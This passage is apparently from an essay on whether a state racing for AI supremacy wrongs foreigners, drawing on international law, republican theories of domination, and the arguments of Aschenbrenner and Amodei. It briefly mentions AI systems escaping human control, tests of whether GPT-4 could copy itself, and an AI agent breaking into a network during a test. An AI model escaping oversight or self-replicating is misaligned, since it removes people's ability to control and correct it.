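People have faced versions of this problem before. Three Manhattan Project physicists studied whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably" unable to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for more research. He says the people in charge went ahead in both cases. But the physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the first test, so its last sentence is weak evidence of how sure they were when the test took place.

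Arthur Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people then alive, that chance means about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the figure that troubles Häggström. Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times Compton's threshold. The episode created no rule, and a few people made the decision in secret, without asking even their allies' citizens.

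The main legal rule on harm across borders comes from a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Canada had to pay damages, and the smelter had to limit its emissions. The World Court endorsed a broader form of the principle in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. But the tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, which is harder to provide for a danger that has not yet come about than for damage already done.

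In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft articles on preventing harm across borders. They cover activities that are likely to cause significant harm and those that have a small chance of causing disastrous harm. Many people would put advanced AI in the second group. A state planning such an activity should assess the risk, tell the countries that might suffer and consult them about prevention. It may go ahead without their agreement if it takes their interests into account, so the duty to warn and consult them does not give them a veto. The articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to physical consequences, so lawyers could argue over whether they cover an AI system that spreads through computer networks.

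The people of the Marshall Islands had no effective say in the nuclear tests carried out there. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the islands between 1946 and 1958, while it governed them on behalf of the United Nations. In 1954, after fallout from the largest test had burned and sickened people on inhabited atolls, the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but they continued for four more years. Under a settlement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a fund of $150 million. A special tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

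In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the World Court for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three without deciding whether the states had breached a duty to pursue disarmament, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split 8–8 in the British case, and the court's president broke the tie with his casting vote.

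In 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, testing, possessing and using them. It came into force in 2021, but it binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has. A similar AI treaty without the United States and China would leave the race legal for both, though neither could easily claim that the rest of the world had silently agreed to it. Bans work better when the major powers join. Cremer and Kemp give the example of the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have discouraged further research.

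### Gains, delays and compensation

A racing state can reply that outsiders could benefit too. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. He says that not building AI would deprive humanity of such benefits. This is a serious argument, because deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented matter as much as deaths from an accident. But it is an argument for building AI, and racing only makes AI arrive sooner. Amodei now wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

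Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose racing brings cures three years sooner, and that they would prevent half of all deaths, which saves 90 million lives. Suppose it also adds 1 percentage point to the chance that everybody dies, which means 82 million expected deaths. Racing then saves slightly more lives than it is expected to take, but it loses more years of life, because most people who die of disease are old. If each person cured lives another 10 years, the gain is 0.9 billion years of life. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, the expected loss is about 3.3 billion years. Measured this way, racing would break even only if it added no more than about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, and far less if future generations count.

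The figures are also based on the assumption that everyone gets the cures at once. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, but few Africans received them before 2003. Developing a medicine three years sooner does little for a patient who then has to wait seven years for it to reach her country. The benefits to outsiders could justify the risk imposed on them only if the racing state had bound itself in advance to share those benefits.

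Holding back can also endanger outsiders if it lets a more reckless state or company develop advanced AI first. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, so restraint by one state would not remove the danger. But a state can reduce the risk to others without trying to win the race. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans as well. Rendall and colleagues think states have the same reason to share methods for controlling AI. It is hard to believe a government that says it is racing for the world's safety if it keeps its safety research secret.

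Compensation could settle the small cases. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network during a test, the developer can pay for the damage. Compensation works less well for grave harm, as the Marshall Islanders found, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. Nozick also pointed out that people fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated, and they may receive nothing for the fear itself.

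A state might instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules. At that rate, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $130,000 per person, and paying everyone outside the United States would cost about $1,000 trillion, roughly nine times what the world produces in a year. Poor people might well accept far less, but mainly because they are poor. At a risk of one in a million, the same calculation gives $13 each, or about $100 billion in all, which a rich country could afford. Häggström holds that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a system, and he thinks they have "utterly failed" to do so.

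## Would dominance by a well-meaning state still wrong those under it?

Suppose a state won the race without a war or an accident, then shared its medicines, attacked nobody and let other countries run their own affairs. Foreigners would have little to complain about in how it treated them, so any complaint would have to be about the power it held over them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to Roman ideas about slaves and free citizens, take that complaint seriously.

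### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive republicanism, often discusses a slave whose master never interferes with him. The law lets the master do as he pleases, so the slave can do what he wants only while the master stays well disposed. If freedom means that nobody interferes, this slave is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. By that definition he is becoming freer, though he has only become better at pleasing his master. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that he hated slavery itself and "not its mere incidents".

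For Pettit, freedom means the absence of domination. Under his 1996 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). A kind master still dominates, because he could change his mind. But interference is not always domination. In one of Pettit's examples, a woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When he refuses to hand it over at once, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because she set the terms.

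Critics reply that people really want security against interference, and that the kindly master is objectionable only because he might turn cruel. Pettit answers that the two views recommend different remedies. Someone who worries only about interference could be satisfied with improving the master's character, whereas a republican wants him to have less power. The same disagreement arises over AI supremacy. If only interference matters, it might be enough for the winning state to have decent leaders and a good record.

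### From persons to peoples

Republicans have long applied the argument to nations. Most people would say that independence makes colonists freer, even if the empire had neglected them so much that they hardly noticed it and their own government taxes and regulates them far more. The English writer Joseph Priestley said in 1769 that the American colonies were in servitude, although Britain governed them lightly, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay "the last penny they have".

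In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit assumes that separate states will continue to exist and asks what freedom would mean between them. He answers there, and again in "The Globalized Republican Ideal" (2016), that no people should live under the domination of another state, an international agency or a multinational company. He is ultimately concerned with individuals. If a foreign power controls a state that represents its citizens, those citizens lose some of their control over the laws they live under.

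Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) divides domination into three parts that are easy to look for between states: one party depends on the relationship, meaning it would lose a lot by leaving; the other party has more power; and that power is arbitrary. Cécile Laborde's "Republicanism and Global Justice" (2010) adds that powerful states can dominate by controlling the rules of trade and finance, as well as by threatening particular countries.

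A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have far more power than any other country, and no country could escape its reach. Whether its power would be arbitrary is less obvious, because a democratic winner would still have courts, a legislature and elections. On Pettit's account, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it share control over it, so American institutions would not help Kenyans, who cannot vote in American elections. On Lovett's account, effective rules known to everyone concerned could be enough, as long as they held up when circumstances changed. Existing American law falls well short of that, since the US Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. A leading state might bind itself more firmly, for instance by treaty, but someone would have to be able to enforce it.

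Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed something close to the kindly master's promise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his suggestion that, once America is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. America would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The adversaries would accept, he writes, because they would know that "their only option is to come to the table". But the deal includes a non-proliferation regime, which would presumably stop them from building superintelligence themselves. America would then be interfering in their affairs after all, by denying them a technology that might have let them resist American power later.

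### Good government by outsiders

A separate objection appeals to self-determination. Anna Stilz argues in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) that people have an interest in living under institutions they can regard as their own joint work rather than as imposed by outsiders. In *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), Margaret Moore stresses that it is valuable for people who share a place and a history to control the conditions of their life together. On either view, outsiders can wrong a people by ruling it, even if they rule it well.

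The United States, Britain and France occupied western Germany in 1945, let the Germans form a government of their own in 1949 and ended the occupation in 1955. If they had stayed in charge instead, and the West Germans had been just as rich and safe under the same laws, most people would still think that the Allies had wronged them. The UN General Assembly took a similar view of colonies in 1960, when it declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The vote was 89 to 0, with nine abstentions, including the United States and Britain.

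How far each objection applies to AI supremacy depends on what the winner does. If it left Kenya alone, Kenyans would still elect a parliament, set taxes and run their schools, so Stilz and Moore would have less to object to. Their votes would settle every question except those on which the winner insisted on its own way. The republican objection would be just as strong, because the winner could overrule any Kenyan law whenever it liked. If the winner instead governed the whole world under fixed and public rules, Lovett's version of the republican objection would be weaker, but Kenyans would no longer govern themselves.

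Both objections are harder to apply to people living under a dictator. Pettit thinks only states that represent their people have a claim against foreign domination, and says it "would be madness" to make the external freedom of an oppressive state an ideal. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, replies that even a people under a dictator keeps its basic power to constitute itself politically, and that a foreign state that dominates the dictator also dominates this power. If Iranians overthrew their rulers in a world with a supreme state, they could set up only the kind of government that state allowed. Gädeke also denies that benefits to individuals can simply make up for this, because she thinks that argument treats a continuing relationship as a series of separate acts, some of which may do good. She is right that a good act does not end the relationship, but the act may still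 be worth having.

### What countries can do about American power now

Small states already live under great powers. The CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president in 1954, and American troops invaded Panama in 1989. Neither country could stop the United States. If this was domination, a Guatemalan might ask how AI supremacy would be different.

The new element would be the completeness of the domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can be dominated even if nobody has total power over them. The degree depends on how many of their choices someone else could interfere with, how easily, and how important those choices are. At present, even very weak countries can make interference difficult. Iceland had no army and about 220,000 people when it fought Britain over fishing in the 1970s. It threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavík, and in 1976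 Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit.

According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect AI to bring dominance think the leader could overcome such defences and neutralise its rivals cheaply and at little risk. In their view, it could use missile defences that make nuclear retaliation ineffective, cyberattacks that disable it, coordinated swarms of drones, and automated industries that produce all of these in enormous numbers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

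| Means of resistance | An example so far | Under a decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | When the United States withdrew its offer to help fund the Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union | All other countries together would be too weak to resist |
| Exit | France left NATO's military command in 1966, and American forces left France the next year | A country could leave an alliance but would still be within the winner's reach |
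| Economic leverage | China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 and obtained a truce in which Washington lowered some tariffs | Automated mines and factories could replace foreign suppliers |
| Nuclear deterrence | North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, deters invasion with a few dozen warheads | The winner could disable the warheads or shoot them down |

Some of these forecasts may be wrong. But a leading state that still depended on Taiwanese chips, or could not find its rivals' submarines, would have a lead but not dominance, and other countries could live with that much as they live with American power now.

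Weak countries often rely on rivalry between strong ones. Egypt got the Aswan High Dam because it could ask either of two superpowers for help. Rivalry did not help Hungary, where Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in 1956 while the United States stayed out. An Estonian worried about Russia might reasonably prefer a distant supreme power to a hostile neighbour. Estonia could choose American protection as an act of self-determination, but it could not make that choice for Brazil. Guatemala's history of American intervention is grounds for objecting to the power the United States already has, so it is a poor reason for giving the United States more.

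### Rights without the means to use them

A well-meaning state might give other countries formal rights, such as seats on a council, access to a court or even a veto. These might be worth little because, as Rost explains, a formal power to overrule someone is not enough without the practical capacity to use it. He is discussing a superintelligent AI system with a limited role in government, which human institutions could in theory overrule, but his main point also applies to states.

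Rost compares this imaginary system with a central bank. Legislators can require the bank to publish its reasoning, make its head testify, and replace its leaders. These checks are largely independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. The checks work because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge how the bank is doing. If the gap in ability becomes too large for legislators to judge this, all the checks weaken together.

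His example from the European Union shows how much an objection can depend on other sources of power. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a formal procedure to object to a proposed law on workers' right to collective action. The European Commission had to review the proposal but was free to keep it. It withdrew the proposal, explaining that governments would not have supported it in the Council, where they had votes. If Kenya objected to a supreme state's actions, its inspectors would have to examine the state's AI systems with weaker systems of their own, or with tools the state had given them. Even if a court ruled in Kenya's favour, nobody could make the state obey.

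The comparison has limits, because people might be unable even in principle to follow the reasoning of Rost's superintelligent system, whereas a supreme state would presumably have human leaders, and foreigners would understand a demand for minerals. Human leaders may also give power back. Rome made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis in 458 BC, and he resigned after about sixteen days. But Rost points out that his advantage over other Romans was limited, and that he lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he did not. A supreme state's leaders might face such pressure from their own citizens, but foreigners would have no way to apply it.

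### Could some group always dominate?

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. All three are kind and leave him in peace, but he is safe only because they choose not to combine, and Pettit does not count goodwill as protection. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. The state can protect people from gangs, but somebody then has to control the state. Pettit gives that task to the people as a whole, who could also combine against any individual.

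If Simpson is right, the rest of the world already dominates Brazil, because other countries could combine against it at any time. In that case, preventing AI supremacy would not make Brazil free.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a collection of people who might combine does not yet have the power to act together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could successfully attack her. Two people who wanted to attack her would have no power to do it as a pair until each knew what the other wanted and they had some plan for meeting. In a healthy society, even asking someone to join in is risky. Some groups do meet these conditions. In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers might all have known that if one of them ordered a black customer out,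 the others would back him up, in which case they dominated that customer even if nobody said a word.

This reply is weaker for states than for joggers, because there are only about 200 governments, they talk constantly, and their armies plan together. Lovett and Pettit accept that a few masters might easily reach an understanding, and that the slave could then have reason to fear them before they dominated him. But a coalition against Brazil would have to unite governments with conflicting interests, some of which would do better by helping Brazil, while a supreme state could act alone. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends a version of republicanism, developed by Gädeke, that explains this difference. On this version, the ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a robust imbalance of power.

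Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue. An advocate of supremacy might welcome this and ask why, if everyone has to trust somebody, the world should not trust the United States. One answer is that it is safer to depend on several parties than on one. Suppose each of three states has a 10% chance of turning hostile in a given decade, independently of the others, and any two must combine to overpower a fourth. The chance that at least two turn hostile is

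3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

To be equally safe, a single state that could act alone would have to be less than a third as likely to turn hostile as each of the three. The true difference is probably smaller because real states are not independent, and a war or panic can turn several hostile at once.

Complete freedom from domination may still be out of reach. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to settle the question. The case against supremacy requires only the weaker claim that some arrangements involve much more domination than others.

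### Inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny rejects the ideal of non-domination. According to a 2024 review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people have claims against being subordinate to others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. On this view, a kindly master's slave can object to being the master's inferior, whether or not he is unfree. In *Replies*, Kolodny calls concerns with domination an "unstable amalgam", made up partly of a wish for protection from invasion. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counters with the Roman idea that people with a master lack freedom however much he lets them do.

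For most purposes, a country facing another state's AI supremacy need not choose between these views, because it would be both inferior and open to interference. The views differ on a case that Simpson takes from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, in which a gentle giant could crush everyone nearby but lives as a hermit, gathering food and meditating. For Pettit, the giant dominates his neighbours. Kolodny might disagree, since Lovett and Pettit report that he thinks a firm disposition not to use one's power is enough to prevent subordination.

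A state that had raced for supremacy and then forbidden others to catch up would not be much like the hermit giant, though a supreme state that wanted nothing from anyone could make that comparison. Even if the state never threatened them, foreign diplomats would soon learn to check its views before voting on anything.

### Accepting one master to avoid a worse one

Non-domination is one good among several. Children live under their parents' power, and few people think families should be abolished to free them. Yet laws that gave children rights against their parents improved families by reducing that power while preserving what is good about family life. Someone who thinks AI-designed cures would be worth some domination should likewise ask whether the world could have them with less. Parents' power also normally ends when their children grow up, whereas a supreme state's might never end.

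A country might also accept a mild dominator to escape a brutal one. Lovett and Pettit agree that a kindly master's subject may be better off than a cruel master's, although both are dominated. Like the impartial case for backing the least harmful winner, this argument depends on whether anyone is bound to win. It also requires evidence that the favoured state would be milder, which many people expect of democracies.

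Even if a state is justified in taking supremacy to prevent something worse, other countries still have a complaint. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the damage and may not move in for good. Similarly, the state would owe other countries the return of their independence once the danger had passed.

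A country still racing for supremacy in AI does not yet dominate anyone. As Simpson notes, Pettit holds that a person does not dominate others merely because he might one day develop superhuman powers. Other countries can still object that its attempt makes it more likely they will be dominated, just as they can object to a higher risk of war. This objection gets stronger as the country nears success, but the country also becomes more able to ignore it.

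The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is a partial precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs to an international agency, but only once a system of inspection and control was working. The Soviet Union refused, and ended the monopoly in 1949 by testing its own bomb. A state with supremacy in AI might make a similar offer in good faith, but other countries that thought the terms unfair could not end its monopoly themselves.

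## Can democratic values justify dominance?

A country might accept a mild master to escape a brutal one, and many people who want a democracy to win the AI race think the world faces that choice. Their case does not depend on putting their own country first. They hold that a democracy with decisive power would leave people everywhere freer than an autocracy with the same power would. In steps, the argument is:

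1. Some state will gain decisive power through advanced AI.
2. An autocracy would use that power far worse than a democracy would.
3. A democracy can get it first.
4. So a democracy may try to get it, and perhaps must.

### Aschenbrenner's version and Amodei's

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for democratic dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands. A dictator with such power could also use it at home, with robot police that would never refuse an order and AI systems that could check every citizen for dissent using nearly perfect lie detectors. Aschenbrenner warns that this dictatorship might be the first to last permanently.

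Aschenbrenner believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts free societies to find and correct their mistakes. He also admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. But his reason for preferring democracy counts against any winner that nobody else could correct, including an American one.

In October 2024, Amodei made a similar case in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and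 accepted the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Soviet Union collapsed, when liberal democracy seemed to have no serious competitor.

Dario Amodei was more anxious by January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if one country's military controlled the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", other countries would be like mice at war with humans. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but he put democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies, including his own, further down the list.

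Amodei limits his claim more than Aschenbrenner does. In 2024 he thought even a temporary advantage would help, and in 2026 he wanted to arm democracies "carefully and within limits". He would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. Even so, his coalition would be strong enough to contain autocracies and restrict how they treat their own people, which is close to supremacy over those states. The coalition's members could restrain one another only if they had comparable AI. If the United States built nearly all of that AI, the other members would depend on American goodwill.

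### Does somebody have to win?

Nobody has shown that any state will gain decisive power. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to keep a large enough lead for long enough to spread its values unchallenged. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to Amodei's September 2026 essay, complains that people rarely explain what a country would lead in, by how much or for how long. A better AI model does not mine minerals or build drones, and one country might have the best model while the other has more factory robots. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could disable American weapons by cyberattack and the United States could neither stop the attack nor recover from it.

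Amodei's partial answer is that AI-driven research could turn a small lead into a runaway one, and that nuclear weapons might not protect the countries that fall behind. He says defences against drones and hackers might work, but only if the defender's AI is about as powerful as the attacker's.

These worries support keeping up with an autocracy, and Amodei himself says that the usefulness of defences comes down to a balance of power. But he thinks a balance would not be enough, because each power could still crush dissent among its own people, as the rival empires do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That is a serious concern, but acting on it would mean that free countries seek power to change how other countries treat their citizens, as well as to protect themselves.

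### Would an autocracy be worse?

There is strong evidence that democracies treat their own people better than autocracies do. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, and the economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. More recently, China has detained around a million Uyghurs in camps. Amodei adds that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. For example, East German security forces did not fire on the some 70,000 demonstrators who marched through Leipzig in October 1989, but machines might have.

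The evidence about how democracies treat foreigners is more mixed. The political scientist Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that liberal states almost never fight each other but often fight non-liberal states. France held free elections throughout its war in Algeria, while its army tortured prisoners there. French voters approved self-determination for Algeria in a 1961 referendum, so democracy helped correct the abuse, but only after six years of war. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and argues that the American president has invaded one sovereign country and tried to starve another.

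People may also favour the side they know best. *How Good Would a CCP-Dominated AI Future Be?*, an essay by an Australian who supports the American side, asks whether that preference is "just selfish", since the author has American friends and has spent more time in the United States than in China. The question is fair, but bias doesn't make the preference wrong. Someone with no ties to either country could compare how the two governments treat dissidents and reasonably prefer to live under the American one.

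Another difficulty is that a comparison of today's governments may not hold for as long as supremacy lasts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a democratic winner has a 1% chance each year of turning into a lasting dictatorship. The chance that it does so within 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

and within a century it is about 63%. If a year of democratic supremacy does a tenth as much harm as a year under a dictator, the average harm over the century is about 0.43 times that of a dictatorship throughout. The democracy would still be the better winner, but by much less than the comparison at the moment of victory suggests. In the earlier example where a winner was practically certain, racing was better for the world only if the racing state's supremacy would do less than a third of the harm of its rival's, so this change alone would reverse the result.

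The 1% figure may be far too high for a rich country. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But no leader of those countries had an army unable to disobey. An autocratic winner might also become freer over time, as South Korea and Taiwan did in the 1980s, which would narrow the gap further.

The argument that democratic values justify dominance depends on the winner being able to control its AI. Bauschard points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient tools when he discusses China. If neither government could control them, it would matter much less which one built them. A ruling party obsessed with keeping power might even be quicker than a democratic government to shut down a system that threatened its control. But officials in an autocracy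 may be afraid to report bad news. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus, and an engineer who found a dangerous flaw in a prestigious AI system might keep quiet for fear of similar treatment.

Despite these doubts, a democracy would probably abuse decisive power less than an autocracy would. But the difference is probably smaller, and certainly less lasting, than advocates of racing assume.

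### Would the winner still be a democracy?

The United States has large advantages in AI. In January 2026 Amodei thought that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and Bauschard cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many data centres as China. But theft could erase a lead, and Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American laboratories were easy targets for Chinese spies. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the greater danger is that nobody will control what the winner has built. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that Amodei's strategy is flawed whatever one's ethics and against America's own security interests.

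A democracy would also have to stay democratic while pursuing dominance. A race tends to bring secrecy and give more power to the officials and companies in charge of the work. Congress funded the Manhattan Project largely without knowing what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Advanced AI could concentrate power much further, because a government would need the cooperation of fewer soldiers and officials. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones by themselves. He adds that the safeguards against such abuse are already eroding in some democracies.

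American history offers some reassurance. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that modern states might become "garrison states", run by specialists in violence. Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that the United States avoided this during the Cold War, largely because Americans distrusted a strong central government. Democratic institutions also grew stronger in some respects. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed illegal spying on Americans by the FBI and the CIA. Congress then set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies, and in 1978 it began to require warrants for domestic national security wiretaps.

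Amodei wants similar reforms for AI. He points out that the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution. In the past nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and identify disloyal citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this. He also suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee the most powerful systems, and wants the public to watch AI companies closely. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

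These are sensible proposals, but the Church committee did its work about thirty years after the Cold War began. It could also rely on the agencies' need for money from Congress and on staff who were willing to testify. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, the safeguards will have to be written and tested before then, which takes time. A government that is racing refuses domestic rules that would slow the work, so it is unlikely to adopt such safeguards in time.

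Aschenbrenner answers that a lead would provide the time. He says a government with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its AI safer, whereas one with a two-month lead could not stop at all. The government could use the same pause to strengthen oversight. But this argument supports only a lead of limited size, and it depends on leaders willing to use that lead to limit their own power.

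### What voters can authorise

Even if a democracy could win, would stay democratic and would rule far better than its rival, it would still need a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines telling an expert who wants to be in charge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Defenders of democracy usually raise this objection themselves against rule by the wise. A professor may understand tax policy better than most voters, but that gives her no right to set their taxes.

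An elected government answers Estlund's question by pointing to its voters. About 77 million people, slightly under 1% of the world's population, voted for Donald Trump in 2024. Their votes gave him authority to govern and defend the United States under its constitution, but not authority over Kenyans, because American voters had no such authority themselves. An American government may still be more legitimate at home than a Chinese one.

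Some democratic theorists conclude that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. Robert Goodin defends this principle in a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". Before any vote, someone must decide who may take part, and people cannot decide that by voting without first deciding who may vote on it. Existing electorates usually consist of people who share a territory or a nationality. Goodin thinks these ties matter because people who share them tend to have linked interests, so it would be more accurate to include people according to their interests.

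But whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. To escape this circle, Goodin would include everyone whose interests any possible decision might affect. He accepts that nearly everyone in the world would then have a vote on nearly everything. Since this is hardly practical, he also considers weaker remedies, such as making states compensate outsiders they harm.

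Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to share in it, because some decisions belong to one person. Robert Nozick gave a well-known example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Four men propose to the same woman, and her choice will greatly affect all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, if Norway decides to stop drilling for oil, it affects drivers in Germany, but most people would leave the decision to Norwegians.

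Other theorists therefore argue that only people whom a decision subjects to someone's power should have a say in it. Arash Abizadeh, for example, argues that a state must justify its border controls democratically to foreigners as well as citizens, because it uses force against both. This narrower principle leaves the woman free to choose her husband and Norway free to close its oil fields. But a state seeking AI supremacy cannot rely on it, because supremacy is meant to put other peoples in its power. A state could claim that keeping up with its rivals is mainly its own business, but it could not claim this about gaining the ability to overrule everyone else.

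A worldwide vote on the AI race is unrealistic, and a government that waited for one might lose to a rival. That is a reason to act without the world's permission in an emergency, but the government would still lack that permission even if its own citizens had voted for it to act.

### Whom people abroad trust

Surveys can test the claim that people in other countries would welcome a democratic winner, though they cannot replace votes. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports the median share of people across 25 countries who trusted the European Union, the United States, and China to regulate AI effectively. The EU came well ahead of the United States, and China came last. A median of 55% trusted their own country to do it, slightly more than trusted the EU.

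The next survey had different results. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) gives the figures on trust for seven middle-income countries, where China came first.

| Trusted to regulate AI | 25 countries (published October 2025) | 7 middle-income countries (February to June 2026) |
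|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | not reported |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The two columns cover different countries, so they do not show that trust in China rose by 16 points. The seven countries are also a small and unrepresentative part of the world. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than they trusted the United States or the EU, but people in Japan or Poland might not.

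A third poll points the other way. Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries, and most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). China still trailed on trust. The choice of countries seems to affect poll results a great deal, and the wording of the questions may as well.

General opinion of the two powers has also shifted. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Schulman, 2026) reports that ratings of the United States fell in a survey of 36 countries, amid growing concern about its foreign policy and the health of its democracy. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) reports that by July, people in most of the countries Pew surveyed saw China more positively than the United States. A Pew researcher told Euronews that warmer views of China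 probably explain much of the trust in its handling of AI.

China's popularity does not show that it would rule well. People far from China may know little about Xinjiang and may be reacting to one American president. But an American government that seeks supremacy on other people's behalf cannot claim that they would obviously choose it. None of these surveys asked whether any country should be able to dominate the world. In 2025, people were more inclined to trust their own government with AI than to trust any of the three powers with it.

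### Liberal rule over other peoples

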